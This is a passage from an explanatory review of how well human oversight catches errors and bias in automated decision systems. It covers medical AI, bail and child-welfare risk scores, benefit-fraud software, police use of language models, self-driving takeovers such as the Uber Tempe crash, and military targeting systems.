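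The doctor's ability also matters. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a 2026 study with 652 physicians in which a recent AI model beat the less experienced ones but not the experts. A hospital that asks its most junior doctors to check such a model may be choosing the people least able to correct it, though they may still need to do the work to become experts.

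Sánchez suggests that AI helps more with images than with difficult diagnoses because its output is easier to check. Screening software points to a spot, and the doctor can quickly look there. A language model gives a conclusion in fluent prose, and checking it may take as much thought as reaching a diagnosis independently. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, screening software that flagged possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. However, another study raises the concern that doctors' unaided detection declines after they get used to such help.

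No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it also fits the eye-tracking results. A radiologist can examine a false mark and dismiss it, but when the AI fails to mark a cancer, she can find it only by searching the whole image as carefully as she would without the AI.

### Why clinics differ from experiments

AI errors are much rarer in clinics than in most experiments. Researchers studying how doctors respond to wrong advice have to show them plenty of it, or they would need thousands of cases. For the same reason, they often include a larger share of patients with disease than a clinic would see. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, whereas fewer than 1% did in the MASAI trial.

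When the AI rarely makes errors, even strong automation bias may do little damage overall. Suppose 7 women in 1,000 have cancer and the AI fails to mark one cancer in ten. If radiologists' detection rate for those unmarked cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in the eye-tracking experiment, they will miss about 0.2 extra cancers per 1,000 women. The radiologists in MASAI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI than without it. The AI's benefits could therefore have outweighed automation bias in the trial even if the bias was as strong as in the laboratory.

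Even so, radiologists may well notice a smaller share of AI errors in clinics, since people tend to miss rare targets. The extra detections also don't help the patients whose cancers radiologists miss, so a programme with good overall results still has a reason to look for these errors.

A radiologist who accepts a bad suggestion in a hospital could harm a patient and face a complaint or lawsuit, risks that are absent in an experiment. Dratsch thinks that feeling accountable can reduce automation bias, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). But most experiments also leave out the interruptions, queues and tired staff found in hospitals, which could increase the bias. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

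A radiologist's answer in an experiment is also usually final, while screening programmes often have a second reader. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German system, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently and may refer it to a consensus conference. One reader can catch a cancer that the other missed because of the AI, unless the AI misled both.

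In MASAI, most women got less of this protection. The AI's risk score determined which examinations got a second reader, so a cancer wrongly scored as low-risk went to a single radiologist, possibly with no mark to draw her attention. The AI's most dangerous kind of mistake therefore got the least review. The interval cancer results suggest that this did not cause many additional misses, but a programme that adopts the same rule with different software should check this for itself.

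Later tests correct many of the remaining errors, mostly false alarms rather than missed cancers. In MASAI's interim results, about 28% of the women recalled after AI-supported screening had cancer. Further tests cleared the other 72%, who went through worry and inconvenience but usually not unnecessary treatment. If both the AI and the radiologist missed a woman's cancer, she had no further test to catch it and might not learn of it until she developed symptoms or returned for her next screening, which in Sweden is usually one and a half to two years later. False reassurance from AI is therefore more dangerous in screening than a false alarm.

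AI used in clinics is not always more accurate than AI used in experiments. *The impact of AI feedback* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used an AI that had performed well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. In a study published in 2021, researchers compared the system's predictions with the records of 38,455 hospital stays. It had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had been reviewing those alerts one patient at a time, so they had no way to see how many cases the system was missing.

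## Does human review protect people from wrong or biased decisions about them?

Outside medicine, researchers rarely have a test as reliable as a biopsy to check decisions against, so they have run experiments with past cases or used chance events, such as a software fault or the near-random assignment of judges. Most of the tools they studied calculate a score from a person's records and are much simpler than a language model.

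### Judges and risk scores

Many American courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or be rearrested before trial. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested whether people could improve on such a score. They asked 554 members of the public to estimate this risk for 25 real defendants each. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew what they had gone on to do. Some participants saw the score and others did not. Each estimate earned

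1 − (*p* − *y*)²

points, where *p* is the estimated probability and *y* is 1 if the defendant missed court or was rearrested, and 0 otherwise. People without the score averaged 0.756 points and people with it averaged 0.786, but the score alone earned 0.807. The participants also couldn't tell how well they were doing, and those who were more confident tended to be less accurate.

Most of the judges in one large mid-Atlantic city did no better than these participants, despite having training and experience that the participants lacked. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions there. An algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant, and judges overrode 18% of its recommendations. Of every 100 defendants, they detained about 10 whom the algorithm would have released, and released about 8 whom it would have detained.

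A judge may override the algorithm because they want to release more people than it would, which isn't necessarily a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people had been in jail, where they could not miss court or be rearrested, so the researchers had to estimate what they would have done if released. They could do this using the records of similar defendants who got a lenient judge, because the court assigned judges almost at random.

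On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and racial fairness.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants just after a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

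These results are about a narrow task. The law in that city required bail judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, whereas a sentencing judge may have legitimate aims that a risk score leaves out. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. A judge who did ask might learn something useful. Under these conditions, a defendant's protection from a wrong recommendation depended heavily on which judge was assigned to the case.

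### Why judges follow or ignore a score

Reviewers also think about who will be blamed if a decision turns out badly. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not set money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges could already see the scores, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the scores. The recommendation made judges 30% to 40% more likely to decide against money bail for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

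Albright's explanation is that judges could share the blame with whoever designed the recommendation if a released defendant committed a crime. The results for people accused of minor offences who had no recorded risk factors support this. Judges learned almost nothing new from these people's risk scores, yet the rate of decisions not to set money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Even so, Kentucky's judges followed the tool much less than its supporters had hoped. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimated that the share of defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed it, but it actually rose by 4. The share released without posting bail rose by more, 13 points, presumably because many of those people would otherwise have paid bail and been released. According to The Intercept (2020), more than half of that gain had disappeared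 by early 2016 as judges returned to their old habits.

Public scrutiny doesn't necessarily make reviewers more careful. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. This complicates the argument that review makes someone answerable for a decision, since a reviewer who fears blame may choose the decision that is easiest to defend. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, likewise found from interviews in four large courts that judges used scores strategically to manage competing pressures from the institutions around them.

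### Do reviewers correct discrimination?

Human oversight under the EU's AI Act is meant to reduce risks to fundamental rights. Corrêa and colleagues infer that overseers are meant to counter discrimination, but admit that this may be a lot to expect. Reviewers can correct a biased system only if they notice its bias and don't share it.

In New York City, both bail judges and an algorithm treated Black defendants worse than white defendants. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) concluded that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants came from judges treating equally risky people differently. In related work, Arnold and co-authors built a bail algorithm from the city's data without using race. It still recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same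 risk. A judge reviewing these recommendations might remove some of the bias or add to it.

Judges in Kentucky seem to have added racial bias to decisions made with a risk-scoring tool. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, cite 2019 work by Albright, which found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more closely. Together these patterns widened the racial gap in detention, even though the same tool scored everyone.

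Green and Chen found something similar in their 2019 experiment. When the score was higher than participants would have guessed unaided, it pulled their estimates up 26% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. Lower scores had the same effect for both groups. Participants chose a higher risk than the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white ones, partly because they counted some facts twice. The score already reflected a defendant's past arrests and convictions, but participants raised their estimates again for people with long records, who were more often Black.

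A score can also change how much weight reviewers give to risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021), 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about bail and government home-improvement loans. Risk scores made their predictions more accurate but also changed how they weighed risk. In the loan task, participants became more cautious at every level of risk and gave 8.3% less aid. An official who responded the same way could predict defaults more accurately and still do a worse job of running a programme for low-income families. In the bail task, the change in how participants weighed risk increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.

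In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants received advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the experiment with 904 members of the public, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whichever source it came from. In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the officials were unusually alert to discrimination because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had just brought down the government. If so, their caution may fade, but the result still suggests that officials can resist the tendency.

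In a study published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated by gender. About 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI led to less biased decisions, although the participants' own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that people overseeing AI needed guidance on when to override it.

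Even an unprejudiced recruiter would struggle to catch bias by reviewing one case at a time. Suppose software shortlists 50 of every 100 qualified men but only 40 of every 100 equally qualified women. A recruiter who opens a rejected woman's file will usually see a plausible rejection, because 50 of the 60 rejected women would also have failed the standard applied to men. Nothing in the files identifies the other 10. An auditor with access to all the results could find the problem by comparing shortlisting rates. Overriding the software more often would not necessarily help. Angelova and colleagues cite research on hiring in which managers who more often overrode an algorithm's recommendations ended up with worse employees.

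### Child-protection workers who rejected faulty scores

The best evidence that reviewers can protect people comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing these workers a score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records, that estimates how likely a child is to be placed outside the home or reported again. If the predicted risk of placement is especially high, the worker can decide against an investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

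The county later discovered that some of the scores were wrong because database queries had sometimes returned zeros by mistake, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

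Two years later, Fogliato and colleagues confirmed this with more robust methods. Workers appropriately overrode the tool in most cases where its score was wrong, and in particular they avoided dismissing reports when the score was too low. They showed slight automation bias on cases that needed a supervisor's approval. Introducing the tool didn't change racial disparities in investigations, which were substantially smaller than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone.

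The workers had heard the allegation, which gave them good information besides the score. If a caller described an injured toddler, a score of 3 did not make the injury less worrying. They could also look up the family's records, which may have included some of the missing history. The county presented the score as one consideration among several and did not expect workers to always follow it. Workers had screened calls without the score until 2016, so they knew how to do the job unaided.

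This doesn't fully explain why they did better than most of the bail judges, who also had information that the algorithm lacked. The difference in their tasks may matter more. The call workers had to notice that a score didn't fit the facts in front of them, while the judges could improve on the algorithm only by predicting people's behaviour better than a correctly calculated score did. De-Arteaga and colleagues didn't test whether call workers could do that, because they defined a wrong score as one that differed from what the tool should have shown. Most of the errors were also mild. The Allegheny results are therefore good evidence that informed reviewers can catch malfunctions, but they provide much less evidence about whether reviewers can correct a tool that is working as designed.

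A natural experiment in Maryland also suggests that reviewers correct some errors better than others. Fogliato and colleagues describe a 2012 study of judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, judges became more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. This protected defendants, though victims might object to the leniency.

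Some workers protect families from a tool's errors mainly by giving it little attention. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county randomly chose which teams could see a risk score. The study found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. Workers considered very high and very low scores but mostly ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they often said that it put too much weight on a family's history and missed the context.

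The teams' scepticism was partly reasonable, since even among children with the highest score, only 35% were placed outside the home within two years. But a team that dismisses every score it disagrees with gets little benefit from the tool, even when the score reflects something the team missed. The county had only just introduced the tool, so the teams may have used it differently later.

Reviewers in both counties also had someone to talk to, since Allegheny's workers had supervisors and Douglas County's decided in teams. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on such relationships because professionals develop expertise through contact with one another. Banks also worries that an AI system's apparent certainty will make people less likely to ask a colleague. The counties' experience fits this argument, but neither county tested what happened when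 workers reviewed scores on their own.

### Three failures

Michigan offers a rare comparison of decisions made with and without people. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud, often without human review. The agency demanded repayment with heavy penalties and seized wages and tax refunds. It later re-examined its decisions and reported that 85% of about 40,200 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of about 22,600 findings with some human involvement.

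Staff may have prevented many false accusations, but the agency did not assign cases to them at random. They may have handled cases in which fraud was more likely, which would have lowered their error rate even if they had checked nothing. "Some human involvement" could also include cases in which staff did very little. Even in the cases that involved staff, nearly half of the people accused had not committed fraud.

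Part of the problem was missing evidence. MiDAS sent questionnaires to people's online benefit accounts, which many had stopped checking after they found work, and treated a failure to respond as a reason to find fraud. An employee who opened such a file would have seen a discrepancy in the records and no explanation from the claimant. Allegheny's workers at least heard from someone who knew the family. Michigan's staff could have phoned the claimant for an explanation, but only if they had the time and a reason to doubt the software.

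From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select applications for childcare benefits for officials to check manually. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, and that officials were not told why an application had scored highly. The authority could also make a family repay its entire benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a small paperwork mistake. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

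Review at that stage could not remove the discrimination in who got checked. Suppose 10% of applications from every group contain a mistake, and officials check 20% of foreign applicants but only 5% of Dutch ones. They will find mistakes in 2% of all foreign applications and 0.5% of all Dutch ones. Foreign applicants are then four times as likely to face a demand for repayment, even if the officials judge every file correctly. The results also make the model seem right to target foreigners. Better reviewers could have resisted the harsh penalties, but someone would have had to check a random sample of applications as well to discover the bias.

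Doctors at the American insurer Cigna had the authority and expertise to correct mistakes but apparently did not look for them. In 2023, ProPublica reported that a Cigna system checked whether patients' tests and procedures were on a list the company considered appropriate for their diagnoses. If they were not, the system sent the claim to a doctor to be denied. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former company doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

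Cigna replied that the system used simple sorting technology rather than AI, helped to pay doctors faster, and did not prevent care because the patients had already been treated. But patients could still receive a bill, and a doctor can't judge in 1.2 seconds whether an unusual test made sense for a particular person. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so even a perfect appeals process would probably have left most wrong denials in place. The doctors' signatures might satisfy a rule that requires only a qualified person's approval for each decision, but not one that requires that person to consider the evidence.

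### Can police review an AI's analysis?

Language models raise a different difficulty, because they can do the analysis that a reviewer would otherwise do herself. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), Relins and Birks argue that human review is therefore incoherent for many of the tasks that British police want to give to such models. An officer using a narrow tool, such as a face-matching system, adds context that the tool lacks and decides what to do with its answer, without having to check its workings. But if a model summarises the evidence in a case, she can find its mistakes only if she already knows what the summary should contain or works it out for herself. The model is then either unnecessary or saves her no time.

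Relins and Birks also think the model's writing makes its mistakes harder to spot. It writes fluently even when its analysis is unsound, and the reasons it gives for a conclusion may not be the ones that produced it. The trial in Pakistan gives this some support, since physicians trained in AI still did worse when GPT-4o's reasoned advice contained errors.

The argument is strongest for omissions. Suppose a detective would need 400 minutes to read 200 pages of witness statements and another 120 to summarise them. A model produces a summary with 40 claims and gives a page number for each. She can check them all in an hour, at a minute and a half per claim, and will probably catch anything the model invented or distorted. But if the model left out an alibi on page 143, those checks won't reveal it. To be sure of finding it she must read everything, which reduces the time saved from 460 minutes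 to 120 at most.

So this kind of review can make sense, but it takes more time than the people promoting these tools may assume. Checking an answer is often quicker than producing it, and a force could choose to save less time and read the most serious cases in full. It also matters who does the review. An officer who attended an incident can compare a drafted report with what she saw, although the draft may influence her memory. A prosecutor who was not there has much less to compare it with.

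Relins and Birks probably overestimate how well people can oversee narrow tools. They say oversight of these tools is workable because the person brings wider knowledge, and this explanation fits the call workers in Allegheny County. But most of the bail judges made a narrow tool's recommendations worse, and the Dutch risk model was also narrow. A tool with a known error rate is easier to evaluate, but reviewers may still be unable to tell which of its outputs are wrong.

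Senior detectives also review junior colleagues' work without repeating all of it. Relins and Birks reject the comparison because how well a colleague reasons is some guide to whether the conclusion is sound, whereas a model's persuasiveness may even come at the expense of accuracy. They cite experiments with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which techniques that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Those techniques were meant to change people's minds, so the finding may not apply to a tool that summarises statements. Senior detectives also rely on a junior's track record, and a police force could establish a model's track record by running it on closed cases and counting the important facts it leaves out.

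Relins and Birks make a similar recommendation, that police pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed ways to test them on specific policing tasks. They would not exempt supposedly low-stakes uses, because a routine summary of an incident may later be all that a supervisor reads before deciding whether a vulnerable person needs protection. A force that tested its model on closed cases could at least tell the supervisor what kinds of fact the model tends to leave out and when to go back to the original report.

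## Can a person step in when a system acts within seconds?

Doctors and welfare officials can usually set a doubtful case aside until they have checked it. The operator of a system that is already acting may have only seconds before someone gets hurt. In that time she has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the machine has to respond. If these steps take longer than the time left, she can't prevent the harm, even with full authority to intervene.

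### How long a takeover takes

Researchers have timed these steps most often in driving. In a typical experiment, a car or simulator drives itself while the participant reads or watches a video, then signals that she must take over. Takeover time runs from that signal to her first deliberate action, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites a meta-analysis in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, the average was about 1.1 seconds.

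A safe design can't rely on the average takeover time, because some drivers are much slower. When nothing urgent was happening, drivers in one experiment took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. Researchers often test a warning time of 7 seconds, and their recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. More time helps up to a point, but drivers may dismiss a very early warning as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to adapt the warning to the driver and the traffic, and to leave several seconds to spare after the expected takeover.

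The danger often keeps growing after the driver takes control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) studied recordings of people using driver-assistance systems on ordinary roads. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the two vehicles came closer to colliding in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the risk peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Many drivers probably took over because the gap was closing, so these figures don't show that they did worse than the system would have.

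Most of the experiments begin with a signal, so they don't measure how long a driver takes to notice a failure that the system has not detected. That can take much longer, particularly if she has stopped paying attention.

### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness means perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A driver has it if she sees a cyclist, realises that a parked van is blocking the cyclist's path, and expects the cyclist to swerve. A driver who has just looked up from a phone may see the cyclist at once but still need time for the other two steps.

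Drivers stay aware of what is around them partly by controlling the car, because each turn of the wheel requires them to check the road. When a system drives, they can stop checking without immediate consequence, and then find it difficult to take over. In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) attribute this difficulty to complacency and fading vigilance, and link it to mind wandering. Operators may also lose their sense of what the system is about to do, so its behaviour surprises them when they need to correct it.

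Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware of the situation, and less likely to be able to take over, as a system becomes more reliable. Suppose one car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 95% of them. Another makes one every 10,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and catches only 60%. The first car has 50 uncorrected errors per million miles and the second has 40, so a tenfold improvement in the system reduces uncorrected errors by only 20%.

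### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

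| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as "other", a vehicle or a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision but holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
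| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not programmed the system to account for pedestrians outside marked crossings, although the company trained its operators to watch for them. Uber also had the system delay emergency braking for a second, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Uber relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the system didn't warn the operator when the delay began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, which is less than the average takeover time in any study in the meta-analysis.

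Vasquez could have acted without the alert. NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. That is fairly short compared with the takeover times in experiments, though someone already watching the road should be faster than someone returning from another task. While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards where investigators said she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

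Uber had made the job harder. It originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. About five months before the crash, it gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez had already completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber had a camera pointed at her, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at hers.

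Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but the results support Bainbridge's advice to use a reliable automatic response when a failure unfolds too fast for people.

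The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

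The case only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez could have watched the road, and few people would excuse her for looking away for a third of the trip. But Uber knew that the system would sometimes fail, removed two of the safeguards against those failures, and then seldom checked the remaining one. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put a second person back in the car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds.

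### Drivers who watch and remote staff who advise

Millions of ordinary drivers now do a job like Vasquez's. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive to a chosen destination, but the driver must watch continuously and be ready to take over at once. In interviews for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), one driver reported using the system "93 to 95%" of the time. Another, who had monitored aircraft systems, was "always looking for it to make a mistake". That is the right attitude, but the research on vigilance suggests that few people can stay that watchful for long.

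Drivers can also be prosecuted if they fail to step in. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, ran a red light in California and killed two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter.

Waymo's remote assistants advise its robotaxis but do not watch them continuously. A car sends a request for help when it encounters a confusing situation, and its software can accept or reject the advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only a special team in the United States, which handles crashes and other incidents, could move a stopped car remotely.

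Remote assistants would struggle to prevent a sudden collision. Waymo says signals to and from its staff abroad typically take 250 milliseconds each way. At 45 mph, a car travels about 10 metres during the round trip, and another 54 metres if the assistant takes 2.7 seconds to react. Waymo avoids this problem by making the car responsible for everything urgent. People help with slower problems, such as how to get past a blocked lane, when the car can often wait for an answer.

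This arrangement relies on the software to detect when it needs help and to reject bad advice. Senator Markey's office investigated seven companies in 2026, and all seven said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office concluded that an NTSB investigation into an incident involving a Waymo car cast doubt on this claim. Companies also choose for themselves how much delay is acceptable.

### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

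Air-defence crews had to decide within seconds long before modern AI. The American Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew, and a US Navy Hornet on 2 April, killing the pilot.

The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification signal was not working, and the crew had limited contact with other units that might have recognised it. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The crew approved the launch themselves. They had far longer than a driver gets, but without independent information they could do little more than trust the classification or risk assuming it was wrong.

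In the Hornet case, the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to later accounts, the crew had been ordered only to make their launchers ready, but the battery was set to fire automatically, so making them ready led to a launch. The crew misjudged what the system would do next, and predicting that is also part of situation awareness. In 2005, a Pentagon advisory panel criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training that had taught crews to trust its software, and recommended giving operators more control.

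### What the American rule requires

US policy on autonomy in weapons is in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

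The rule does not require anyone to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an official explanation that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no fixed level suits every situation. It would be hard to write a single standard for both a ship's defence against incoming missiles and a drone hunting vehicles near a town. But the term gives little help to an officer judging whether a particular weapon gives her enough control, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised rule for leaving it unclear.

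The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that recommends targets for people to attack with ordinary bombs, even though such software can influence who dies as much as the software in a missile does. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that AI in the war in Iran was already automating or advising on steps before and after firing a weapon.

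### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known account of such software concerns Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military replied that its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

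If the officers' account is accurate, their check could not catch the system's most likely mistake, which was marking the wrong man. Unlike Vasquez or the Patriot crews, they did not need to act within seconds on most of these targets. Sixty officers working 40 hours a week could have spent 20 minutes on each of 37,000 names in about five weeks. An army at war may not want to wait that long, but the time available for each check depends on how many targets it chooses to attack and how many people it assigns to check them.

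Critics raised the same concern at a hearing in Washington in September 2026, warning that AI targeting might move faster than people could authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Positions in 2026

In a June memorandum, the US president told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force.

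AI companies have taken positions too. In February, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over, among other things, whether the military could use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but accepted that the weapons might one day be important for defence. OpenAI requires approved national security customers to preserve human judgement over the use of force. Much like the Pentagon's "appropriate levels", that phrase does not specify how much judgement a person must exercise.

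The United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026 that would ban fully autonomous weapons. Just Security reported in July that governments had made only modest progress, partly because they still disagreed about which weapons count as fully autonomous.

### When the decision has to come earlier

A person can veto an action in time if the system can safely wait for her. A stopped robotaxi can often wait for advice, and a list of proposed targets can wait for an analyst. Some drones can circle until their operator decides. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. The chief executive of Anduril, the American company that makes it, said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision to attack or abort.

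If waiting is dangerous, people have to limit beforehand where, when and how the system may act. A lower speed limit, for example, shortens the distance a car needs to stop. If the driver takes 2.7 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 0.7 g, the car needs about 83 metres to stop from 45 mph and 39 metres from 25 mph. When Uber resumed testing, it kept its cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, which made later interventions easier.

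Weapons that intercept incoming missiles need similar limits, because waiting for approval each time could let the missile through. The Pentagon's directive requires senior review of autonomous weapons but exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against such attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed broader limits in 2021. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to allow others only in situations without civilians and with limits on the type of target, area, duration and scale.

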